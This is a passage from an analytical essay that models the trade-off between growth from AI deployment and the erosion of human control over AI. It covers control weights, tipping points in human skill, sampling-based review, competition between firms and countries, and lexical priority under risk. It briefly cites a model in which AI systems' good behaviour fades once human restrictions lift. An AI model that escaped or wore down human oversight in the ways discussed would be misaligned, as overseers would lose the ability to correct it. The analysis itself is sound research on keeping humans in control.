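where a is the intensity of AI use, from 0 to 1, and p is how much people still explore and test things for themselves. The z² makes rebuilding very slow when capacity is low. As a rises from 0 to 0.58, the level at which capacity settles falls from 0.95 to 0.5. Beyond 0.58 no positive level is stable, and capacity drifts to zero.

In this example, capacity recovers after people give up AI only if it is still above about 0.05, which leaves them a lot of time to reverse the decline. Below that level, capacity keeps falling even without AI, and people need deliberate retraining to restore it. Battu's result also depends on how people use AI. A system that gives finished answers replaces exploration, while one that offers competing hypotheses to test can increase it, in which case more AI use raises capacity.

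These models are all about skill, which is related to control but distinct from it. A doctor whose software can overrule every correction has skill without control, and voters can steer a country without much technical skill. But losing skill reduces control wherever people have to catch an AI's mistakes. In the earlier example of 100 decisions, people caught 70% of bad proposals and h was 0.65. Suppose skill fell from 0.80 to 0.16, as in the simulations by Park and colleagues, and the catch rate fell in proportion. People would then catch 14% of bad proposals and h would be 0.37, even though the division of decisions between people and the AI had not changed.

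To see what a tipping point would mean for control itself, suppose h followed Battu's curve, scaled to start at 1, with T = 60 as the highest possible intensity of AI use:

| Deployment T | Steady loss | Slowing loss | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

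The society with a tipping point has by far the most control at T = 30 but loses all of it at T = 35. A planner who had seen h fall by only a quarter would have little warning, and a permanent loss does far more harm than a temporary one of the same size. Slower deployment at least gives people a chance to learn where the tipping point is.

### What human decisions cost

In Growiec and Prettner's model, keeping humans in control means giving up a great deal of growth. Output requires both physical action and the information that directs it, and more of one can't replace the other. As long as some essential decisions have to come from people, human thinking limits output, however many computers there are. Growiec and Prettner count management, politics and military command among these decisions. They therefore assume growth of 1.75% a year, about the historical rate, if AI doesn't take over,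 and far faster growth if it does.

Some arithmetic shows the force of this argument. Suppose AI makes decisions 100 times faster than people, and people keep a share x of the decision work. If each step has to wait for the one before, the whole process runs

1 / (x + (1 − x)/100)

times faster than it does with people alone. Keeping half the work human limits the speed-up to about 2 times, and even infinitely fast AI could not raise it above 2.

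*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) has a more general limit for research. With unlimited computing power, output can rise at most by a factor of x^(−1/(1 − σ)), where σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0, nothing can make up for a missing task and the limit is 1/x, as in the arithmetic above. If σ is 0.5, the limit is much higher:

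| Share of work that stays human | AI 100 times faster | AI infinitely fast | AI infinitely fast, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 9 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1% | 50 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Even the strictest version lets people keep more of the decision work than Growiec and Prettner's figures suggest. If growth rises in proportion to the speed of decisions, which is only a rough guess, Jones's growth rate of 10% requires decisions to be made about five times as fast, and people could keep 19% of the decision work. Growth of 30% would leave them 6%.

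Decision work also differs from control. The share x counts work by the time it takes, whereas h counts the decisions that matter most. A parliament that sets the budget once a year does a tiny fraction of a country's decision work, and the rest of the country carries on while it debates. People could similarly make 80% of the high-level decisions while doing 1% of the work. Human decisions slow the economy only when AI systems have to wait for them.

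Growiec and Prettner could reply that a delay holds up more work as everything else speeds up. If AI works 100 times faster than people, it could do nearly two years of human work during a week of debate. In a war, the side that debates may lose, and Growiec and Prettner suspect that the pressure to let AI decide is strongest in war. The bottleneck argument is therefore strong for urgent decisions but weak for constitutions and long-term plans.

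For routine decisions, people can check a sample. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions and people review 100 at random. If 5% of the decisions share a flaw, the sample has a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them. If a single decision is disastrous, the chance of finding it is 1%. Sampling is likely to catch common flaws but miss rare catastrophes, so people need to review the most dangerous decisions individually. Some work is also much easier to check than to do, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* gives protein structures and mathematical proofs as examples.

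Keeping people skilled also takes time. In the example where experience would fall from 10 to 2, people must spend 20% of their time practicing to hold it at 6. This is less of a burden than it sounds, because AI has taken over much of the work they would otherwise do, and nobody has to wait for them to finish a simulated case.

In Jones's model, the burden of keeping control would appear as slower growth. Suppose that keeping people in charge lowers growth from 10% to 8% per year of AI use. The best T then falls from 40 to 25, and expected welfare falls from 6.70 to 6.23. Welfare without AI is 6, so the slower growth removes two-thirds of the gain from AI. At 6% growth, the planner doesn't use AI at all. These figures exclude the value of the control that people keep and of any disasters they prevent.

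### Why companies and countries give up more

Companies have weaker reasons than a planner to give up profit to preserve human control. Suppose 1,000 equal firms use AI. A firm that uses more of it keeps the extra profit, while the loss of control falls on everyone. Each firm causes only a tiny share of that loss, so holding back alone would preserve almost no control. Since every firm faces the same incentives, together they use much more AI than a planner would choose.

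The same problem affects checking. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a firm pays for only part of the damage its unchecked AI causes, and other firms benefit from what it learns by checking. In the simplest case, a firm that bears one-fifth of the damage does one-fifth of the checking that a planner would want. Battu reaches a similar conclusion about skill. Users get the extra output now, but they value being able to handle unfamiliar problems later less than society does. As long as AI replaces exploration, users adopt more AI than is best for society.

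Firms wouldn't hand over everything to AI, since a company that can't check its own work will sometimes suffer for it. Strict liability or compulsory insurance would make firms bear a larger share of the damage and so give them more reason to check. These measures work less well for a gradual loss of control, because no court could determine how much of it each firm had caused.

A government could go further and impose a control floor. Growiec and Prettner doubt that one country could make such restraint work, because others might not cooperate. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One keeps a floor and grows at 2% a year, while the other has no floor and grows at 10%. The cautious country's share of their joint output falls to 31% after 10 years, 17% after 20 and 8% after 30, even though its own economy has grown by 82% over those 30 years. If influence over the world follows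 output, most of the two countries' influence then lies where people have given up control. The cautious country also faces any extinction risk from its rival's AI without getting the faster growth.

Output is only a rough guide to power. For example, a small country with nuclear weapons is hard to coerce. How much the floor on human control slows growth matters more. If it lowers growth from 10% to 8% rather than to 2%, the cautious country still has 35% of joint output after 30 years. Ways to keep people in charge that slow growth less would make restraint easier to sustain alone and to agree on.

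If both countries kept the floor, neither would fall behind, but the agreement would have to last. In Lo and Zhao's model, good behaviour that AI systems acquire under human restrictions gradually disappears after the restrictions end, unless people keep rewarding it.

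## What if control is one more term in the welfare function?

The simplest way to bring human control into Jones's model is to treat it as one good among others. Utility becomes

u = 6 + log c − ω(1 − h),

where ω is the control weight, and consumption c and human control h both equal 1 today. Jones has no such term, so the results below only illustrate what it would do to his model. A world 55 times as rich as today's but without any human control now scores 10 − ω instead of 10. It still beats the present, which scores 6, unless ω is above 4.

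### What a control weight means

With log utility, losing all control is as bad as losing a fixed share of consumption, 1 − exp(−ω). At ω = 1, the share is 63%. Someone who consumes $40,000 a year would then accept living on about $14,700 to keep humanity from losing all control.

The weight can also be expressed as an extinction risk. Life at today's consumption is worth 6 and death is worth 0, so a loss of ω is as bad as an immediate extinction risk of ω/6.

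| Control weight ω | Consumption people would give up to avoid losing all control | Rise in consumption that would make up for losing it | Equally bad risk of extinction today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 1.6 times | 8% |
| 1 | 63% | 2.7 times | 17% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 4.5 times | 25% |
| 2 | 86% | 7.4 times | 33% |
| 4 | 98% | 55 times | 67% |

A weight ω above 6 would mean people would rather die than live without control at today's standard of living. Few people would say that, so 6 is a reasonable upper limit. Nobody has yet estimated ω, and narrowing the range further would take surveys or evidence from people's past choices.

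### How far to push deployment

One more year of AI use still raises utility by g. It now also removes some control, and it still carries a chance δ of losing everything. Continuing pays as long as

g − ω × (control lost that year) > δ × [6 + log c − ω(1 − h)].

With ω = 0 this is Jones's own rule. At T = 0 people still have all their control, so the first step pays only if

ωκ < g − δ·v(c₀),

where κ is the erosion rate and v(c₀) = 6 is today's value of a year of life. The right side is 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04. If each year of use removes 2% of today's control, ω has to be below 2 for deployment to start at all.

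When control falls along a straight line, a control weight works just like slower growth. At ω = 1 and κ = 0.02, each year of use adds 0.10 to utility through consumption and subtracts 0.02 through lost control, as if growth were 8%. The best deployment is

T = 100 − 6 / (0.10 − 0.02ω),

which falls from 40 to 25 as ω rises from 0 to 1. The risk of extinction falls with it, from 33% to 22%. So a planner who cares about control also ends up running less risk of extinction, without caring any more about extinction than before.

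If each year of use instead removes 5% of the control that remains, the result looks very different:

| Control weight ω | Steady loss: best T | Control left | Welfare | Slowing loss: best T | Control left | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.20 | 6.70 | 40 | 0.14 | 6.70 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 0.33 | 6.45 | 41 | 0.13 | 6.41 |
| 1 | 25 | 0.50 | 6.23 | 43 | 0.12 | 6.13 |
| 1.2 | 21 | 0.58 | 6.16 | 44 | 0.11 | 6.01 |
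| 1.5 | 14 | 0.71 | 6.07 | 0 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 6.00 |

When control is lost at a slowing rate, a planner who cares more about control deploys slightly more AI, up to a point. Once the weight on control, ω, passes about 1.2, the best T drops from 44 to zero.

This is partly because people can't lose control they no longer have. By T = 40, the loss of control from another year of use is only 0.007 at ω = 1.

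The rest has to do with extinction, because a future without control is worth less and humanity therefore has less to lose. At T = 40 and ω = 1, survival is worth 9.14 instead of 10, so the expected loss from a 1% risk of extinction is about 0.009 smaller. That is more than the 0.007, so the planner continues deployment a little longer. In this example, a higher ω favours further deployment once less than a sixth of today's control is left, at about T = 36. On the straight line, another year at T = 40 would mean a loss of 0.020 from reduced control, while the expected loss from extinction would be only 0.008 smaller, so the planner holds back.

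The sudden drop to zero comes from comparing the whole package with no AI at all. Humans lose nearly all the control early, before the consumption that makes up for it arrives. At ω = 1, welfare falls from 6 to 5.97 by about T = 6, returns to 6 at about T = 15 and peaks at 6.13. A planner who took small steps and stopped when welfare fell would never start, but one who inherited a society already at T = 15 would continue to T = 43. So whether the first step raises welfare is a poor guide to whether a large deployment would.

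However, I would not trust the upward creep much, because it depends on valuing every unit of control equally. People might care far more about the last 10% of control, which could include the power to switch the AI off, than about the first 10%. If ω·log h replaces −ω(1 − h), every halving of control lowers welfare by the same amount. With slowing loss and ω = 0.5, the best T then falls from 41 to 20.

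The discount on extinction is also questionable because it assumes that survivors never regain control. If they might, extinction would destroy that chance too, so a powerless society would have more to lose than the formula implies.

### The price of lost control

In a model that runs through time, the planner needs to know what it costs to lose a unit of control today. Suppose lost control comes back at a constant recovery rate. The loss costs ω per year at first, then less and less, both because control recovers and because later years count for less. Adding up all the years gives

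price of lost control = ω / (discount rate + recovery rate).

At ω = 1 and a discount rate of 2%, the price is 1/0.02 = 50 if the loss is permanent. If control recovers at 5% a year, which closes half the gap in 14 years, the price is 1/(0.02 + 0.05), or about 14. The planner can charge this price for the control that each year of deployment removes, much as a carbon tax charges for each tonne of emissions.

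Suppose the first year of AI use removes 0.02 units of control, permanently raises consumption by 10%, and brings a 1% risk of extinction. In the same units, the extra consumption adds 0.10/0.02 = 5 to welfare and the extinction risk subtracts 0.06/0.02 = 3, leaving a gain of 2. If the lost control never returns, it subtracts another 1, which is half of that gain. If control recovers at 5% a year, the loss subtracts only 0.29.

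Recovery changes the answer substantially. In the steady-loss example with ω = 1, it raises the best T from 25 to 36. It also raises, from 2 to 7, the weight at which the planner refuses to start. Whether people can regain control may matter more than how much they value it, and should be easier to investigate.

A more patient planner values both control and the benefits of growth more highly. If the loss of control is permanent, both values rise by the same proportion and the best T stays the same. If control recovers, a more patient planner is more willing to deploy, because the extra consumption lasts forever while the loss of control is temporary. Lowering the discount rate from 2% to 1% raises the value of recoverable control from 14 to 17 but doubles the value of permanently higher consumption.

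If humanity continues to face a risk of extinction, the formula's denominator should also include that hazard rate, because a loss of control no longer reduces welfare once humanity is extinct. A continuing hazard of 1% a year lowers the welfare loss from permanently losing control from 50 to 33.

Assuming a constant recovery rate is a bigger problem. If control has a tipping point like the one in Battu's model of adaptive capacity, it may recover from a small loss when it is well above that point but never recover from the same loss when it is close. The price would then have to rise steeply as control fell toward the tipping point, and a planner who kept it at 14 would notice too late that it was too low.

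### Does control matter more to richer people?

Under log utility, subtracting ω from utility is the same as cutting consumption by 63% (at ω = 1). At other values of γ, the parameter for how quickly extra consumption loses its value, these are different assumptions:

- In the additive form, utility is u(c) − ω(1 − h), so losing control costs the same amount of utility however rich people are.
- In the multiplicative form, utility is u(c·exp(−ω(1 − h))), so losing control costs the same share of consumption however rich people are.

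At γ = 2, where utility is 7 − 1/c, people who had lost all control would give up the following shares of their consumption to get it back (with ω = 1):

| Consumption (today = 1) | Multiplicative form | Additive form |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 33% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 7.4 | 63% | 88% |
| 55 | 63% | 98% |

In the additive column, control becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer. When γ exceeds 1, the utility of an extra dollar falls faster than consumption rises. Halving consumption therefore lowers a rich person's utility less than a poor person's, while losing control lowers both by the same amount. Jones points out that poorer people have more reason to gamble on AI because extra consumption raises their utility more. An additive control term widens this difference between rich and poor, since the poor would also accept a smaller gain in consumption in exchange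 for giving up control.

Because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1, the additive form implies that no amount of wealth can make up for losing all control if ω is large enough. The threshold is 1/(γ − 1), the most that even infinite consumption can add to today's utility. This is 1 at γ = 2, and 2 at the γ of 1.5 that Growiec and Prettner favour. Their cornucopia, with its benevolent AI ruler, would therefore be worse than the present for anyone with an additive weight above 2. In the multiplicative form, consumption only has to rise 2.7-fold to make up for ω = 1, whatever γ is.

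The choice between the multiplicative and additive forms matters most for what a society should do once it is rich. It has less effect on the best T in Jones's model, because at γ = 2 the planner stops before anyone gets very rich. With steady loss and ω = 1, the best T falls from 4.5 to 3.1 in the multiplicative form and to 2.0 in the additive one.

Climate economists have had the same argument. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting* (Weitzman 2011) compares the two forms for damage from global warming, with γ = 2. In its example, 2°C of warming costs 2% of consumption at today's income, and consumption then grows at 2% a year for 150 years. To prevent 4°C of warming at the end of that period, people today would give up 0.4% of consumption under the multiplicative form and 7.5% under the additive form, almost twenty times as much. Both forms fit the same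 damage at today's income, so we can't distinguish them using evidence from today.

Weitzman says the multiplicative form suits damage that money can offset, such as higher food prices or a greater need for air conditioning, while the additive form suits damage to things that wealth doesn't easily replace, such as health and biodiversity. He doesn't say which form is right.

In 2008 the economists Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson tested a utility function in which people consume ordinary goods and an environmental good, and each is a poor substitute for the other. Weitzman shows that with the values they chose (γ = 2 and an elasticity of substitution of one half), this function is exactly the additive form. When they put it into DICE, William Nordhaus's model of climate and the economy, the optimal limits on emissions were far stricter than with multiplicative damage, even though they added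 no uncertainty about the climate.

By the same test, control that people value for its own sake belongs in the additive form, since a bigger house doesn't give anyone a say in government. If people dislike losing control because an AI-run economy would serve their wishes less well, the multiplicative form is better, since more output can make up for poorer service. A planner who believed people value control for both reasons could include both terms.

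Even an additive term doesn't guarantee that people keep any control. *Optimal Growth, Resource Amenities and the Preservation of Natural Environments* (Krautkraemer, 1985) studies places that are valuable both for the resources in the ground and for being left undisturbed. It finds that rising consumption isn't enough to justify preserving any of them permanently, even if commodity prices are falling.

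Suppose AI carries no extinction risk, control falls by 2% of today's level per year of use, and ω = 1. Under log utility, each year of use raises welfare by 0.10 through consumption and lowers it by 0.02 through lost control, however rich people become, so the planner keeps using AI even after no control is left. At γ = 2, the yearly gain from consumption shrinks as consumption rises, and the planner stops when consumption is five times today's level, after 16 years of use, with h at 0.68.

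Krautkraemer also finds that the initial stock of capital can affect how much a society should preserve. In the example with γ = 2, a society that already consumed five times as much as we do would give up no control.

Krautkraemer also finds that if people enjoy a natural environment as it is, the resource in it starts at a higher price, and that price grows more slowly. Slower growth is enough because an owner who enjoys the resource benefits from it every year, while an owner who can only sell it needs the price to rise quickly to make waiting worthwhile. For control, this would mean a high charge on deployment from the beginning. If a planner introduced the charge only once control had become scarce, people would already have used up too much of it.

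### Control as part of the quality of life

A third option is to multiply all of utility by a quality weight, such as 1 − (1 − h)/6. At today's consumption, where life is worth 6, losing all control then lowers utility by 1, as it does with ω = 1. When life is worth 10, it lowers utility by 1.67, because losing all control always removes one-sixth of utility.

In Jones's model with log utility, applying this weight lowers the best T from 25 to 14 with steady loss of control, and from 43 to zero with slowing loss. The weight shrinks the benefit of growth and the harm of extinction in the same proportion, so a powerless society no longer has a special reason to take risks. The two versions imply opposite policies even though losing control today is equally bad in both.

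Loss of human control could also lower the quality weight in Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence. In the model, people die at a rate of 1 in 40 per year before a successful launch and 1 in 1,400 per year afterwards, and life has quality q₀ before and q₁ after. Launching carries a risk that everyone dies at once, and safety work reduces this risk at a rate r. Bostrom compares delaying the launch to delaying surgery, where a patient may get a better surgeon by waiting but could die of the disease first.

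With a discount rate ρ, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

p* = B(C − A) / (C(B + r)).

Here B is the death rate before launch plus ρ, A = q₀/B is the value of never launching, and C is q₁ divided by the sum of ρ and the death rate after launch. Bostrom's examples make life after launch two or ten times as good as life before. The formula works just as well if lost control makes it worse. With 3% discounting and safety work that cuts the risk by 10% a year, it gives:

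| Quality after launch (before = 1) | Highest risk at which to launch at once | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 34% | none |
| 2 | 25% | none |
| 1.5 | 22% | none |
| 1 | 15% | 3 years |
| 0.75 | 9% | 8 years |
| 0.6 | 2% | 20 years |
| 0.5 | never | never launch |

The top of the table shows what Bostrom calls saturation. Once life after launch is very good, making it even better changes little, because the planner mainly wants to get there alive. If superintelligence would otherwise double the quality of life, a loss of control that removes a quarter of that quality lowers q₁ from 2 to 1.5, and a planner facing a 20% risk still launches at once. If life would otherwise be only as good as today's, the same loss delays the launch by five years.

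Discounting explains why halving the quality of life after launch rules out a launch here, although the same halving hardly mattered in Bostrom's undiscounted model. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life after launch count as about 33, and the 40 years that people have left without a launch count as 18. Life after launch therefore has to be at least 56% as good as life now for a launch to be worthwhile, however low the risk.

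When Bostrom lets the speed of safety work vary, the best plan is often to reach the necessary technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. Safety should improve fastest during that pause because researchers could test the actual system. He keeps q₁ the same however long the pause lasts, but if people also used the time to build institutions that kept them in charge, q₁ would rise and a longer pause would be worthwhile.

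Pausing could also reduce control. One way a pause might backfire, according to Bostrom, is that its enforcement system pushes the world towards totalitarianism. A model that counted only the safety gained from waiting would leave out this loss of control. Bostrom's model covers only people alive today, so it would also leave out any control that their descendants lost.

### The Human Utility Factor

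*The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) proposes a welfare measure that scores how much of the working week a country should automate. The score multiplies a term for agency by terms for wellbeing and economic stability.

Let x be the number of hours automated out of a 40-hour week, and s the share of the freed time that goes to family and rest. The agency term is

[1 − (1 − s)x/55] × employment rate × income sufficiency,

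where 55 is the weekly total of work, family and rest time. Income sufficiency is 1 as long as wages cover a living wage and falls below 1 when they don't. Wellbeing rises with time for family and rest. Economic stability depends on income per person, inequality and employment.

This is agency in the sense of having time, a job and enough money. The term doesn't measure who makes decisions, so if an AI system took over the government and left jobs, wages and free time as they were, the score would stay the same. It can't replace h, although a model could include both.

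The best amount of automation depends mostly on s. Kandasamy reports an optimum of zero hours for a country like the United States (s = 0.10), about 20 hours for one like Canada (s = 0.70), and about 29 hours for a Nordic-style country (s = 1). Recomputing the formula gives the same optima to within an hour.

The paper's threshold for s, below which no automation is worthwhile, doesn't hold up as well. Kandasamy's equation is

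threshold = 1 − p/(p + i).

For the US, p = 0.039 reflects the productivity gain from automation, and i = 0.012 reflects how strongly automation raises inequality. These values give a threshold of 0.24, although the text elsewhere puts it at about 0.42.

The threshold should be the value of s at which the first automated hour leaves the score unchanged. Differentiating the full formula at x = 0, with the freed time split equally between family and rest, gives these proportional changes per hour:

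| Effect of the first automated hour | Change in the score |
|---|---|
| More time for family and rest | +0.0670s |
| Higher productivity | +0.0017 |
| Less agency | −0.0182(1 − s) |
| More inequality | −0.0005(1 − s) |

They add up to zero at s = 0.20. Kandasamy leaves the first line out of the equation on the grounds that wellbeing equals 1 when there is no automation. But the threshold depends on the slope of wellbeing, not its level.

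The published equation also understates how quickly agency falls. Leaving out only the wellbeing line would give a threshold of 0.91, but the two errors nearly cancel out, so the published result is much closer to 0.20. The conclusion about the United States still holds, because 0.10 is below both 0.20 and 0.24. However, the claim that the threshold doesn't depend on how much people value free time is wrong. Halving the two exponents that measure this raises the threshold to 0.33, and doubling them lowers it to 0.11.

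Another limitation, which Kandasamy acknowledges, is that the agency term can only fall as automation increases (unless s is 1), although AI tools that make workers more capable might raise it. Leaving out this possibility makes automation look worse than it may be.

Multiplying the terms is meant to stop a country from making up for poor agency with high wellbeing. This works only when agency is exactly zero, since otherwise doubling wellbeing cancels out halving agency. This happened in Kandasamy's simulation, where firms, households and a government learned by trial and error and pushed automation to between 30 and 40 hours a week under American conditions. Agency fell from about 0.95 to around 0.7 as wages dropped below the living wage, but wellbeing more than doubled and the total score rose to between 1.4 and 1.7.

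A score with h as a fourth factor would have the same weakness whenever h is above zero. When h is zero, the penalty would be too severe, because a rich society without control would score the same as an extinct one. Kandasamy addresses the weakness in the original score by enforcing a separate minimum level of s, however high the total is.

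## What if control always comes before consumption?

With log utility and a control weight, enough extra consumption makes up for any loss of control. People who think humanity shouldn't trade control for wealth at all need lexicographic priority, in which consumption matters only when two outcomes have the same level of human control, h. The name comes from dictionaries, where "azure" comes before "baby" because of their first letters, whatever letters follow.

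Even a large control weight ω doesn't have the same effect as giving control lexicographic priority. In Jones's model with steady loss of control, a planner with ω = 2 doesn't use AI (T = 0) when growth is 10%. If growth is 20%, the same planner chooses T = 80, which leaves people no control and carries a 55% risk of extinction. A planner with lexicographic priority chooses T = 0 in both cases.

### A ranking that no single score can express

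In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that no welfare score can reproduce this ranking. Suppose such a score existed. At each level of h, a future with consumption of 2 would score higher than one with consumption of 1, leaving a gap between the two scores. Both futures at a higher level of h would score above both at a lower level, so the gaps would never overlap. Every gap contains a fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), so each level of h between 0 and 1 would have a fraction of its own. All the fractions can be written in a single endless list, so the levels of h could be listed too. But no such list can contain every number between 0 and 1, so the score can't exist.

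The proof requires h to vary continuously. If h were the share of ten listed decisions that people make, it could take only eleven values, and the score 10h + c/(1 + c) would rank control ahead of consumption. Each additional human decision adds 1 to this score, and consumption always adds less than 1.

Without a score, the planner can still choose in two stages. The planner first finds the policies with the highest h, then picks the one among them with the highest expected welfare, as Jones defines it.

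### Why consumption never counts

In the running example, any deployment lowers h, so the first stage leaves only T = 0, however fast AI would make the economy grow. This holds even if AI erodes control slowly. If each year of use removed only a millionth of today's control, 40 years of use would remove 0.00004 of it and raise consumption 55-fold, but the planner would still choose T = 0.

Strict priority is just as demanding for a society that has already lost some control. With h at 0.650, the planner would give up almost all consumption to raise it to 0.651.

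If control always comes first, consumption matters only when two policies give the same h, which almost never happens when h varies continuously. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls, the philosopher who made this kind of priority famous, argued that a principle can come first only if it sets definite requirements that a society can fully meet. If the first principle were to maximise something, such as total utility, the later principles would have no effect. "Keep h as high as possible" is a principle of this kind.

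If the planner ignores small differences in h, say those below 0.01, its preferences can go round in a circle. With steady loss at 2% a year, T = 0.4 removes 0.008 of today's control, so the planner treats it as tied with T = 0 on control and prefers it for its higher consumption. T = 0.8 beats T = 0.4 for the same reason. But T = 0.8 removes 0.016 compared with T = 0, which is too much to ignore, so T = 0 beats T = 0.8. A planner who took one small step at a time would end at T = 40 with h at 0.2, just like a planner who didn't care about control. The psychologist Amos Tversky found circles like this in people's choices between gambles in 1969.

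Rounding h to fixed steps removes the circularity, but the policy then depends on the step size. The planner could use about three months' worth of AI if h is rounded to two decimals, and two and a half years' worth if it is rounded to one.

### Enough control, or enough wealth

A better fix gives control priority only up to a level that is good enough, such as 0.8. The planner then treats all futures with h of at least 0.8 as equal on control and chooses among them by expected welfare. Below 0.8, more control still takes priority over any amount of consumption. With steady loss, every deployment up to T = 10 counts as equal on control, and the planner picks T = 10, which raises consumption 2.7-fold. A control floor at 0.8 gives nearly the same result.

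Giving control priority only up to a threshold of 0.8 lets consumption count, but the planner's choices then depend heavily on that number. The planner would give up any amount of consumption to raise control from 0.79 to 0.80, and would let control fall from 1 to 0.80 for one extra dollar of consumption. This is defensible if something important changes at 0.8, for instance if people below it could no longer take back decisions they had delegated. Otherwise, it is hard to see why the value of control should change so abruptly.

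Rawls put the threshold on wealth instead. In his theory, basic liberties such as free speech and the right to vote come before economic gains, but only once a society has developed enough for people to exercise those liberties effectively. His original reason was that further economic gains matter less, relative to liberty, as living conditions improve. Humanity's control over its future isn't one of Rawls's basic liberties, although the right to take part in government comes close. Applying his rule to h therefore uses the rule's structure without his full argument for it.

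Suppose "developed enough" means $40,000 of consumption per person, roughly the American average. Compare a society at that level with one that consumes $5,400, where a year of life is worth 4 times yearly consumption instead of 6. With steady loss, the rules give:

| Rule | Poor society: T | Poor society: h | Rich society: T | Rich society: h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's rule, no priority for control | 60 | 0.00 | 40 | 0.20 |
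| Strict priority | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Priority up to h = 0.8 | 10 | 0.80 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Priority once consumption reaches $40,000 | 20 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 |

Strict priority keeps the poor society's consumption at $5,400 forever, which is the strongest reason to reject that rule. If control has priority only up to h = 0.8, consumption can rise to about $14,700. Under the Rawlsian rule, consumption reaches $40,000 and then stops growing, and the society accepts an 18% risk of extinction while it grows.

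Rawls allows a society to restrict liberty for the sake of development only if this is necessary to reach conditions in which everyone can enjoy equal liberty. If control recovers at 5% a year, the poor society could meet a similar condition, because h would climb from 0.6 to 0.9 in about 28 years. If lost control never comes back, the poor society would gain wealth by giving up the control that the wealth was supposed to make possible. Rawls's exception wouldn't cover that, and the poor society would be back at T = 0.

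It is also unclear whether humanity as a whole is rich enough. Jones uses American values, but the planner chooses for everyone, and billions of people consume less than $5,400 a year. A planner who looked at average consumption could judge the world rich enough long before its poorest people were.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in 1973 that people above Rawls's threshold might still reasonably give up some political rights for a large rise in prosperity. Hart seems right. If extra wealth matters less as people get richer, the amount they require in exchange for control should rise, as it does in the additive form of the welfare function when γ is above 1. But this argument doesn't imply that the amount is infinite.

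### Small risks to control

So far we have assumed that the planner knows exactly how much control each policy removes. In practice nobody does, and uncertainty is the biggest problem for absolute priorities.

Suppose one policy gives a 90.1% chance that humanity keeps control, with no growth, while another gives a 90.0% chance with a 50-fold rise in consumption. A planner who gives strict priority to the chance of keeping control chooses the first policy. With log utility, the 50-fold rise adds 3.9 to welfare, so a planner who put a finite weight ω on control would do the same only if ω were above 3,900. For comparison, being alive today is worth 6 in the same units.

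Philosophers worked on this problem before anyone applied it to AI. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Jackson and Smith consider a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Someone might hold that killing the skier is wrong, whatever the consequences, if the threat is unintentional. But nobody on the scene can be sure whether it is, so anyone who holds this view must decide how confident they need to be that the threat is intentional before they may shoot.

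*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) extends the problem to every theory in which one kind of reason outweighs any amount of another. Such a theory needs a rule for cases where it is uncertain whether the overriding reason applies, and Huemer considers three possible rules.

Under zero tolerance, any chance of violating the overriding reason is enough to rule out an action, and almost every action carries some chance. If breaking a promise were absolutely wrong, for example, every action would be wrong, because it might break a forgotten promise. For control, zero tolerance would rule out using AI, but it might also rule out not using it, since people could lose control of their future in other ways.

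Under **maximal tolerance**, control takes priority over consumption only when a violation is certain, which almost never happens. A planner who was 99.9% sure that AI would end human control could still go ahead for a large enough gain in consumption.

Under a **risk threshold**, the planner may weigh a risk to human control against other goods if its probability is below some level, such as 1%. Above that level, no benefit is large enough to justify the risk. But small risks add up, so the rule can allow every step in a sequence that it forbids as a whole. For example, a step with a 0.9% chance of ending human control is permissible on its own, but ten independent steps of this kind have a combined risk of 1 − 0.991¹⁰, or 8.6%, and a hundred have a risk of 60%.

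Huemer considers this a contradiction because it violates a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". On this principle, if A is right whether or not one does B, and B is right whether or not one does A, then doing both should be right. The "whether or not" condition excludes cases like a bomb with a red wire and a blue wire, where cutting either one alone defuses it but cutting both sets it off. In that case, cutting the red wire is right only if one doesn't cut the blue one.

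The threshold causes the opposite problem when the priority is a reason to act. Huemer imagines a donor who ranks artistic masterpieces above any amount of poverty relief and can support two artists, each with slightly less than the threshold chance of producing a masterpiece. Each gift is a mistake when judged alone, but their combined chance exceeds the threshold, so the donor should make both. A society trying to regain lost control would face the same puzzle with two projects that each had a 0.9% chance of success.

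### How defenders reply

The most promising reply is to apply the threshold to a whole course of action instead of to each step. A planner who has already taken one 0.9% risk would then not be allowed to take another.

Huemer answers with the example of criminal courts. If punishing an innocent person is absolutely wrong, and the threshold covers all trials together, then a large society can't have courts, because over millions of trials they will almost certainly convict someone innocent. It is also unclear whose past risks count. If each juror counts only their own, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent might need 99% confidence to convict again, while another jury needs only 95%.

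These objections are weaker for human control than for courts, because humanity can permanently lose all control only once, whereas courts make mistakes repeatedly. Jones's planner also chooses one T for everyone, so there is no question about whose risks to count. A total limit of 1% would allow ten equal steps of about 0.1% each. The limit would be much harder to apply among separate firms, since twenty of them could each stay at 0.9% and together create a risk of 17%. It would also have to be divided between generations, because an early one could use it all up. If every available policy exceeds the limit, as in the choice between 90.1% and 90.0%, the limit is no help in choosing between them.

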